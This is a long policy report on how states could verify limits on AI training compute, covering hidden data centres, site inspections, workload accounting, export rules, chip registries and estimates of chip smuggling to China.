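Neither optical nor radar satellites can see a pod at that depth, but both can see the ships and shipyards needed to build and install it. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the necessary power cable. Ships broadcast their positions, and radar can reveal one that has switched off its transmitter. The study also assumes that only 20 to 30 shipyards could build the pods, but notes that mass production could spread the work to more. Foreign states and public researchers can watch the ships and yards, but they would miss a cable laid before monitoring began.

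Maintenance could expose the site again, because raising a pod for repair requires a vessel above it. A state could avoid some of these visits by relying on spare parts already in the pods, but this would harm the training run.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a hidden data centre is much less likely to be on the seabed than underground or in a disguised building on land. That ranking is plausible, but the study examines the two alternatives in less detail than the seabed. It calculates heat, noise and area for the underwater site and compares the other two with it in a few sentences.

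### What people and paperwork add

People can reveal things that satellite images don't show, such as what a building is for. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These totals probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees. But the companies had no reason to keep their teams small. A state could restrict a secret project to a few closely watched people, and would need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

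Some of those people might come forward if they had protection and a reason to. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that a state could also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. Asylum matters more than money because an employee of a secret state project risks far worse than dismissal. Inspectors could also interview known AI researchers, who Scher says plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Interviews would be more useful than a reporting channel for finding an undiscovered site, because the monitor can choose whom to question without knowing where they work.

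Foreign states can recruit human sources without waiting for volunteers. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with noise and disinformation. It also says that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where officers will meet their sources, which would make recruitment harder.

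Suppliers' records are most useful when few companies can provide what a site needs. A state that wanted an underwater data centre might have to hire one of the few firms that have built one, and that firm's staff and accounts could then provide evidence. A data centre in an ordinary industrial building needs no such specialist, but it still needs chips, cooling and electrical equipment, and financial investigators can look for large purchases of these. They can find out least when the state buys everything from companies it controls.

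A monitor that receives a tip or finds a suspicious invoice still needs to inspect the site. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

### Can a frontier-scale site stay hidden?

Some writers are fairly confident that a state could not hide a large AI data centre. A project from a 2024 AI Safety Fundamentals course concluded that a state might mask individual signs of a large training site, but that monitors could detect it from several signs together. Scher and Thiergart call 100,000 H100s in one place "likely detectable", although they think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious and say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

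The view that hidden data centres are likely detectable assumes that their signs are hard to suppress all at once. Heat and power use are hard to suppress, but a monitor also has to recognise them, and the course project drew on examples such as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which nobody was hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten show how individual detection methods can fail, but they acknowledge that their analysis of concealment is thin. They also say that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, and they give no example of a hidden site that large. The two views are compatible, because a hidden site can be likely to be detected even if successful concealment cannot be ruled out.

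The two sides also aren't always talking about data centres of the same size. Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents, ten times the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, and there is a strong case that a state couldn't hide a site that big. The case is weaker for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and it will weaken further as chips improve. By Epoch AI's projections for 2028, a site of that size could draw only about 20 MW.

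The remaining doubt matters more when the compute threshold is lower. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about ten months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies some time to expose it. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a site a tenth of that size would break the agreement in about three days, even without splitting the run over several sites, so the monitor would have to find it before it was switched on.

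## Inspecting a known data centre

An inspection gives a monitor access to a facility whose address it already knows. In practice the monitor is a domestic regulator or an international inspectorate, because foreign states and public researchers have no right of entry.

Inspectors can count the equipment, monitor it between visits, or check what it runs. Counting requires a right of entry, and monitoring also requires seals, cameras and repeat visits. Checking the workload is much harder because it requires either reading a developer's most valuable secrets or using instruments that mostly don't exist yet.

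### One inspection, step by step

No AI agreement yet gives inspectors access to data centres, so the procedure described here comes from proposals and from nuclear arms control. As a first step, Baker and colleagues would require everyone who owns or uses a large cluster, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, to declare confidentially what they own and what they use it for. Oracle would declare the chips at the Abilene campus, and OpenAI would declare what it uses them for.

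A list of data centres and chips is less sensitive to declare than a full account of their use, which includes the model itself, its training data and its code. The list doesn't help a competitor build a model. An enemy could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

The inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find in the building. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately, since inspectors need only enter, count the chips and set up cameras. Abilene would contain about 400,000 chips if they were all Nvidia B200s, so inspectors would probably check serial numbers on a sample of them. Even a sampled count is much better evidence of capacity than a photograph of the cooling equipment, because the inspectors can see which chips are installed.

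Inspectors next look for chips that the owner did not declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities against their plans, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. This practice is called design information verification, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres. It is harder at a site finished before the agreement began.

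Metering electricity does little to reveal hidden chips at a very large site. At Abilene's 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, a hidden room with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 8 MW, or 1% of the campus's IT power. Those chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about a month. In a 20 MW building, the same room would account for 40% of the power, which a meter would detect.

A correct chip count can be out of date a week later. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported AI chips and later re-exported them. An inspector who visited between import and re-export would have found every chip in place.

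Inspectors would leave cameras behind to catch this. Data centres already have security cameras, but the owner controls them. The nuclear agency's cameras are tamper-evident, meaning they show signs of any interference, and its inspectors check them on site. Tamper-evident enclosures around servers would work like seals, and inspectors would examine a random sample on each visit. Cameras and seals can show that the declared chips are still there and that nobody has interfered with other instruments, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

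Finally, if a satellite image or an informant points to an undeclared data centre elsewhere, inspectors need a right to visit it at short notice, like the right in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors' findings may also be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and finally a demand that the owner pause the cluster. If a state refused to cooperate, the other parties could presume it guilty of a serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption deters a state only if the other parties are willing to act on it.

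### Accounting for the computing

Suppose the inspectors know exactly how many chips a site has, and the agreement forbids training runs above some compute threshold. They could try to observe every calculation, but it is enough to show that the site had too little spare computing power for a forbidden run:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − chip-hours of verified work

The accuracy these accounts need depends on the threshold and the size of the site. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of full speed.

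| Compute threshold | Chip-hours needed | Share of one month at a site with 100,000 H100s | Share of one month at a site with 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 10% | 1% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 96% | 10% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 694 million | More than the site has | 96% |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors at the smaller site could leave half of the month's work unexplained and still rule out a violation in that month. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to keep the unexplained share below 1%, or below 0.1% if a violator spread the run over a year. Baker and colleagues accept that instruments attached to chips from outside will leave significant margins of error, so these instruments suit high thresholds much better than low ones.

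#### Power

Sensors on the chips' power supply can reveal undeclared work if the declared work seems to take longer than it should, the chips use more electricity than it requires, or the detailed pattern of power use does not match it. Each comparison requires a good estimate of how fast the declared work could have run on that hardware and how much power it should have used. Baker and colleagues list making that estimate among the unsolved research problems.

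A more modest use of power readings is to tell training from inference. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a state is trying to fool the monitor. It becomes easier if the state allows temporary access to its code, because the monitor can then record how much power training and inference each draw on that hardware. But a rule may forbid only some kinds of training, and power readings are too coarse to show which kind is running.

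#### Rerunning a sample

Inspectors can check declared work by repeating some of it. The developer keeps intermediate results from the training run, along with the data and code. The inspectors choose segments at random, run them again on chips they trust, and see whether they get approximately the same results. They can't expect an exact match because AI calculations can vary slightly from one run to the next.

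The sample can be small. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspectors rerun *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments are false, rerunning 300 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, however long the training run was. But this assumes that a false segment always fails when rerun. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate results and still pass, and tests to catch this are another open problem.

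The inspectors also need suitable chips. If they use the same chip model as the developer, a hidden flaw in its design could corrupt their results too. To avoid this, they could ask the developer to convert its code for other hardware, or they could imitate the original chip in software. One specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating the chip would cost around 10,000 times the normal amount.

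A successful rerun shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that the site did nothing else. The proposals therefore pair reruns with power readings, which could show whether the site did other work.

#### Network traffic

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. A network tap records some of that traffic, and inspectors could compare the recording with what they would expect from the declared work. To record everything, the taps would have to sit on the connections between individual chips. Those connections are proprietary and sometimes part of the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Taps further away are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. Taps are of little use if the data is encrypted and the owner won't share the key.

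Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, which doesn't require reading the traffic. A site would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The text of a chatbot's answer takes up a few kilobytes and would pass easily. But groups training a model together must exchange updates to its internal numbers. For a model with 100 billion of these, at two bytes each, one full exchange comes to 200 gigabytes. The limit would therefore allow inference but make large-scale training impractical.

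They think a site could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without showing anyone its code. The limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. It also suits only sites that have agreed to run nothing but inference, and many AI data centres, including Abilene, run both training and inference.

#### Features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have security features that could help with inspections. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could record the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have released or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

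These features would give inspectors the most precise information, but they are not secure enough to rely on against a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

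### How much of this exists

| Method | State of development | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, installing cameras | Usable now | A right of entry |
| Checking a building against its plans | Routine at nuclear sites | Experience with data centres |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Access to the site and continued monitoring |
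| Confidential computing | On the market, with one official pilot | Security against a state |
| Rerunning declared work | Tested by researchers in part | Chips that both sides trust, tests for fabricated results |
| Accounting by power use | Research | Reliable estimates of what the work should consume |
| Taps on all traffic between chips | Research | Redesigned connections |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. They give a shorter estimate for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can, for example, save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared workload. They estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version within two years of starting work, and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described many of these technologies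 as unbuilt or untested.

Installing the monitoring equipment would also take time. The most precise accounting might need a sensor or tap for every chip, and the world has about 20 million AI chips. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less accurate.

In the meantime, inspectors could make up for missing instruments with more access. In large part for this reason, Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. This would take substantial political will, because this access is what companies and governments least want to give.

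### Could inspectors steal secrets?

An inspector who could copy a finished model's weights, the internal numbers that make up the model, could give a rival the result of a very expensive training run. Inspectors' instruments are also a risk, since a network tap might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Governments also worry that inspectors would learn about military projects or a building's weak points. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres show that such buildings can be targets.

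One response is to restrict the monitoring instruments. Both sides would agree on a simple, published design, possibly one they developed together. The owner could scan each device before installation, take a random sample apart, keep all of them off the internet and cap how much data they send. Human inspectors can work under similar restrictions. In nuclear arms control, for example, representatives of the inspected state accompany inspectors at all times.

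Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning work on a small cluster that both sides can trust. The monitor supplies, guards and operates the chips, so it knows the results are real. The owner controls the room around the cluster, blocks wires and radio signals, and searches people as they leave. The weights and training data can go in, but only a very short answer, such as "compliant", comes out.

This arrangement protects the weights well because they are far too large to fit in a short answer. It protects small secrets less well, since the purpose of a military project or the idea behind a better training method might fit in a sentence that an inspector could remember.

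Inspectors limited to the shortest answers must also program all their tests in advance, and a clever violator may have done something they didn't foresee. Human auditors could devise new tests as they went along, but they would have to see intermediate results. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors to stop them from passing on what they learn. They also consider using AI auditors and letting the owner have their memory wiped afterwards, but nobody knows when such systems will be reliable enough.

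Publishing an instrument's design creates a similar problem. The data centre's owner will trust the instrument more, but a violator can study the design for ways to falsify its readings. Baker and colleagues propose publishing some of the methods and keeping others secret. This would help the monitor, but the owner would have to accept tests it hasn't seen.

The secrecy objection is strongest against workload checks. Inspectors who only count chips don't need to see a model, its data or its code, and governments already accept comparable visits to nuclear plants. Companies may still object because they keep their chip numbers confidential, but regulators in other industries regularly handle ordinary commercial secrets like these.

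### What governments require today

The United States nearly required companies to declare large clusters. To carry out the 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs and fast-networked clusters above the order's thresholds. *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, says the department would have sent follow-up questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Abilene is about ten times the size of the smallest cluster the rule would have covered. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, and the executive order ended two months later.

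In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for the largest models apply to the model and its provider, so they don't produce a list of buildings. Ansari found that no inspector checks the figures developers report under the Act. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report figures such as their electricity use, but not how many AI chips they have.

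Malaysia plans to require a declaration closer to what an inspection would need. Data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import, counting only chips subject to American export controls. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the government expected to put a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, so the requirement is not yet law.

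The need is evident in Malaysia, whose government has asked Washington for a list of Nvidia chip buyers. Johari told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and that companies that only rent out space may not know who ultimately uses the computing power.

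Electricity use alone is not enough to determine how many AI chips a site has. Epoch AI regularly estimates chip numbers from power use, but these estimates depend on knowing which chips the site has. The Vanguard USA cites an argument by Tom's Hardware that working out the number from power use is "virtually impossible", which is a little too strong. The minister has not said whether operators would declare chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit to check.

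### Site visits as a condition of export

A country that exports chips can ask for access in return. American officials already conduct end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. If a foreign government prevents these checks, the United States may tighten restrictions on exports to companies there, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

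In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have applied this idea to large AI data centres worldwide. The Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described its tiers from a document they had seen:

- Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the buyer would have to use software that prevented linking them into a larger cluster.
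- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the American government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require official visits.

The draft included a possible requirement for security guarantees or investment in American data centres at 200,000 chips or more. RANE's *U.S. White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026) also reported that foreign companies might have to allow site visits by the American government or disclose their business models.

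If the visits applied to sites with between 100,000 and 200,000 chips, as the tiers suggest, the threshold would have been about 250,000 H100-equivalents for sites using Nvidia's B200 or B300. A site less than half that size can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month. The draft would therefore have let American officials visit some of the world's largest data centres, but relied on host governments' assurances for many other important ones.

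The US Commerce Department's planned rule on AI chip exports never took effect. The department posted the draft for review by other agencies on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026). An official quoted in Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* said it "was always a draft and remains a draft".

The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, depends mainly on who a data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026),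 so the rule covers far smaller sites than the visits in the withdrawn draft would have.

But the rule gives the American government paperwork about these sites, not entry to them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists customer checks, licence applications and monthly reports on certain shipments among companies' duties, but lists no site visits. The rule could also change, since the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

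### Where inspectors can't go

Inspectors can visit an undeclared data centre only after someone else has found it through satellites, informants or records, so short-notice visits serve to confirm a suspicion. Baker and colleagues regard such visits as a supplement to other methods, both for this reason and because a developer can spread a training run over many small sites.

States can also refuse entry. An exporting country can punish a refusal by withholding chips, but this threat is weaker against a state that makes its own, as China does with Huawei's Ascend series. A state outside an agreement could even rent computing power to companies from a member state. Those companies could then carry out a forbidden training run abroad, and the monitor would miss it even if it inspected every data centre in the member state.

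Military and classified data centres are the hardest known sites for outsiders to inspect. A government may admit its own regulator, but that is self-inspection, and it has strong reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. Even the EU's energy reporting duty exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection. The jointly trusted cluster could in principle check classified work without revealing it, but the design is unproven, and states are unlikely to try it first on their most secret projects.

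These gaps matter more than their number suggests, because a violator can choose where to break the rules. Baker and colleagues argue that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point in the system. If inspectors caught 95% of violations at declared sites but the monitor found only 30% of hidden sites, a well-informed violator would build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of detection. Better inspection of declared sites would not raise that chance. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centres.

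## Tracing chips from the factory to their owners

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who has held a chip from the factory onwards. A monitor with such a record for every AI chip could detect a secret data centre, because the centre's chips would be missing from their recorded locations. In practice, public researchers have only estimates of who owns the world's chips, and governments have scattered customs and business records.

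### From wafer to scrap

An advanced AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. Different companies make these parts, and a step called packaging joins them. Very few firms can make or package the parts, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes, but almost anyone can buy or resell the finished chip.

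| Stage | Who does it | Record a monitor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Which factories have the machines |
| Logic | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Wafers made for each chip designer |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks delivered to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC, with no rival at similar scale | Finished chips of each model |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Which chips went into which server, and who ordered it |
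| First sale | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | Buyer, delivery address and stated end user |
| Resale | Brokers, cloud companies, other owners | Invoices and customs declarations |
| Scrapping | Owners and recyclers | Proof of destruction |

An individual chip's record would best start at packaging, when the chip first exists as a single object. Packaging and memory are also good places to check the total number of AI chips, because advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) go almost entirely into them. Leading-edge logic wafers are less useful for this, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's supply in 2024 and 2025, and phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest.

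A monitor could therefore compare what the memory makers deliver with what the chip designers report. Each Nvidia B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. If the memory makers had delivered 288 million gigabytes for that model, Nvidia could have made at most a million B300s. If it reported 950,000, it would have to explain the memory for the other 50,000. Some of that memory would be in warehouses and some would have failed testing, so the figures would never match exactly. But a large batch of chips would be hard to hide.

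Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking could work today. They describe a regime, based partly on a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, that would track every new AI chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre. It would allow almost no transfers elsewhere and would stop production at any factory the monitor can't track. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt production at the few factories that matter. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. They also accept that diverting enough chips for a violation, for example during transport, gets easier as the compute threshold falls.

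The problems they leave out are worst after packaging. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be a server assembler, and the assembler may sell to a distributor that sells to a cloud company. Each company knows its own supplier and customer. Tracing a chip through the whole chain would require somebody to collect all their records, across several countries, and to collect new ones each time a chip changed hands.

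The registry also needs to record when chips are scrapped, because chips fail in service and owners replace old ones with more efficient models. If owners could report chips as destroyed without proof, the registry would gradually accumulate records of "destroyed" chips that might still be running.

### Owner and location

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips without using any of these private records. Epoch AI first estimates each designer's sales, mostly from company earnings, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. When an AI developer rents its chips, the database credits them to the cloud provider. The database doesn't record where any of the chips are, and American companies often build data centres abroad.

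Customs records have the opposite weakness, since they show which country a shipment entered but often not who finally received it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 analysis of such records, which found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The 72% and 71% figures measure different things, because some of those companies' chips are abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

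A regulator that knows a chip's owner and country still doesn't know its address, but can ask the owner for it. Not having the address matters most when the owner is outside the regulator's reach or gives a false answer.

### What the world count can rule out

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million "chips". Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. It had traced 15.7 million H100-equivalents (78%) to named companies. It attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including both smaller known companies and unknown ones.

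The 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by "other" owners, or 4.5 million with China's, are not a reliable upper limit on how many could be hidden. That total includes the chips of many ordinary businesses with nothing to hide, and it leaves out any chips that named companies keep in undeclared facilities. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure doesn't show where each chip is.

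Smuggled chips make the ownership categories even less reliable. Epoch AI's figure for China excludes them, but Nvidia was paid for them, so they are probably counted in the world total under the wrong owner.

The total is also an estimate. The estimate for Google's own chips alone ranged from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than China's entire share. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. They cover only the five largest designers and exclude unsold stock.

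These accounts make it very unlikely that anyone secretly owns as much computing power as Google, since all the "other" owners together have less than Google. But they can't rule out much smaller hidden facilities. One percent of the "other" category is about 34,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under three months.

The count is also becoming outdated. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, about half of all the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew as fast as sales, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the same share were still unassigned, the "other" category would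 then exceed 8 million.

Growth at the largest companies partly offsets this. The five large American companies' share of the world's computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so a regulator could cover more of it by approaching the same five owners. But the number of chips outside those companies is still growing, and a hidden facility needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up.

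### Checking a registry by random sample

A registry would replace these estimates with a list of individual chips, each with a serial number, an owner and a site. The monitor would still have to check that the list is accurate. Inspectors can't visit 20 million chips, but they can check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the registry lists one million chips or a hundred million.

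The catch is that 1% of a large registry is a lot of chips. The table assumes a registry of 20 million H100s.

| Missing chips | Share of registry | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | What the missing chips could train in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 300 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A few hundred checks would be very useful with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but inspectors would need tens of thousands with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also have to repeat those checks often enough to detect chips that disappear between rounds.

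Inspectors also have to sample individual chips at random rather than whole sites. Counting every chip at 30 randomly chosen data centres would be much cheaper, but if the registry covered 1,000 sites and all the missing chips belonged to one of them, inspectors would have only a 3% chance of choosing that site. They could improve their chances by visiting large or suspicious sites more often, or by checking chips remotely using the travel time of signals.

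A serial number on its own doesn't prove that a chip is present. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee cites a case in which smugglers deceived inspectors who relied on serial numbers. Inspectors therefore need some way to identify the hardware itself.

Inspectors who sample chips from the registry can't detect chips that were never registered. They could check every entry and find every chip in place while a factory sold unregistered chips to a secret buyer. Only production figures from memory makers and packaging plants could reveal those sales.

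The closest public example of such a check concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia inventoried the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. This doesn't prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

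The American government has not settled where Megaspeed's chips are either, even after more than two years and with an inventory, an inspection and a cooperative manufacturer. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents made an on-site check with the Singapore police, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The case is now a criminal investigation, but the departments' joint statement announced no charges against the company.

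### How many chips are smuggled

Smuggling to China is the best-studied way for chips to leave the chain of custody. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

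Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it collected public allegations about chips that smugglers had diverted or that had gone missing, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most and has the weakest support. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch based that figure partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. About nine-tenths of the alleged 282,000 comes from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other the server maker Supermicro, and neither has been proved in court.

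On the Chinese side, Epoch AI estimated the number of dealers and multiplied it by the number of chips each sells. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch AI's estimate ranges from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass the dealers, it estimated a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

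The closeness of the two results is only weak evidence that they are right, because ranges this wide would overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong, and some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both. The claim that smuggling amounts to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents is fairly secure, but the choice between 300,000 and a million is mostly a judgement about how much smuggling goes undetected.

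Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch AI's but compatible with it. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, though his industry sources said it was under way by early 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called those data "patchy and likely unreliable". An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips are recent, powerful models.

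Researchers can check for signs of smuggling at little cost by comparing published trade statistics, without finding smugglers or needing any company's cooperation. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference of about $3 billion consistent with smuggling. That sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro allegations, or a little over a quarter of the 660,000. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, so the gap is supporting evidence rather than a separate measurement of smuggling.

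Smuggling may also help explain why China has just over 5% of the world's computing power in the ownership figures but about 10% in the customs figures. Adding 660,000 H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million in the ownership count would raise China's share to about 9%. The two datasets cover different periods, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

### What the court cases reveal about the records

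In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, because exports to those countries did not need an American licence. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that, in one order, a manufacturer sold the company 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list recorded their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, an associate told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

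If the indictment is right, the manufacturer had a buyer, an invoice and a destination on file, but its records didn't show where the chips went after the sale. Prosecutors pieced that together from bank records and emails. One clue was the more than $176 million that Earthmade received in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, an unusual source of payment for data centre equipment. Investigators can get such records once they suspect somebody, but a routine check of the manufacturer's sales wouldn't include them.

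In the larger Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that was passing them on to China, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them there. A Supermicro co-founder charged in March 2026 has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Altogether, the Trump administration says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reported that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300.

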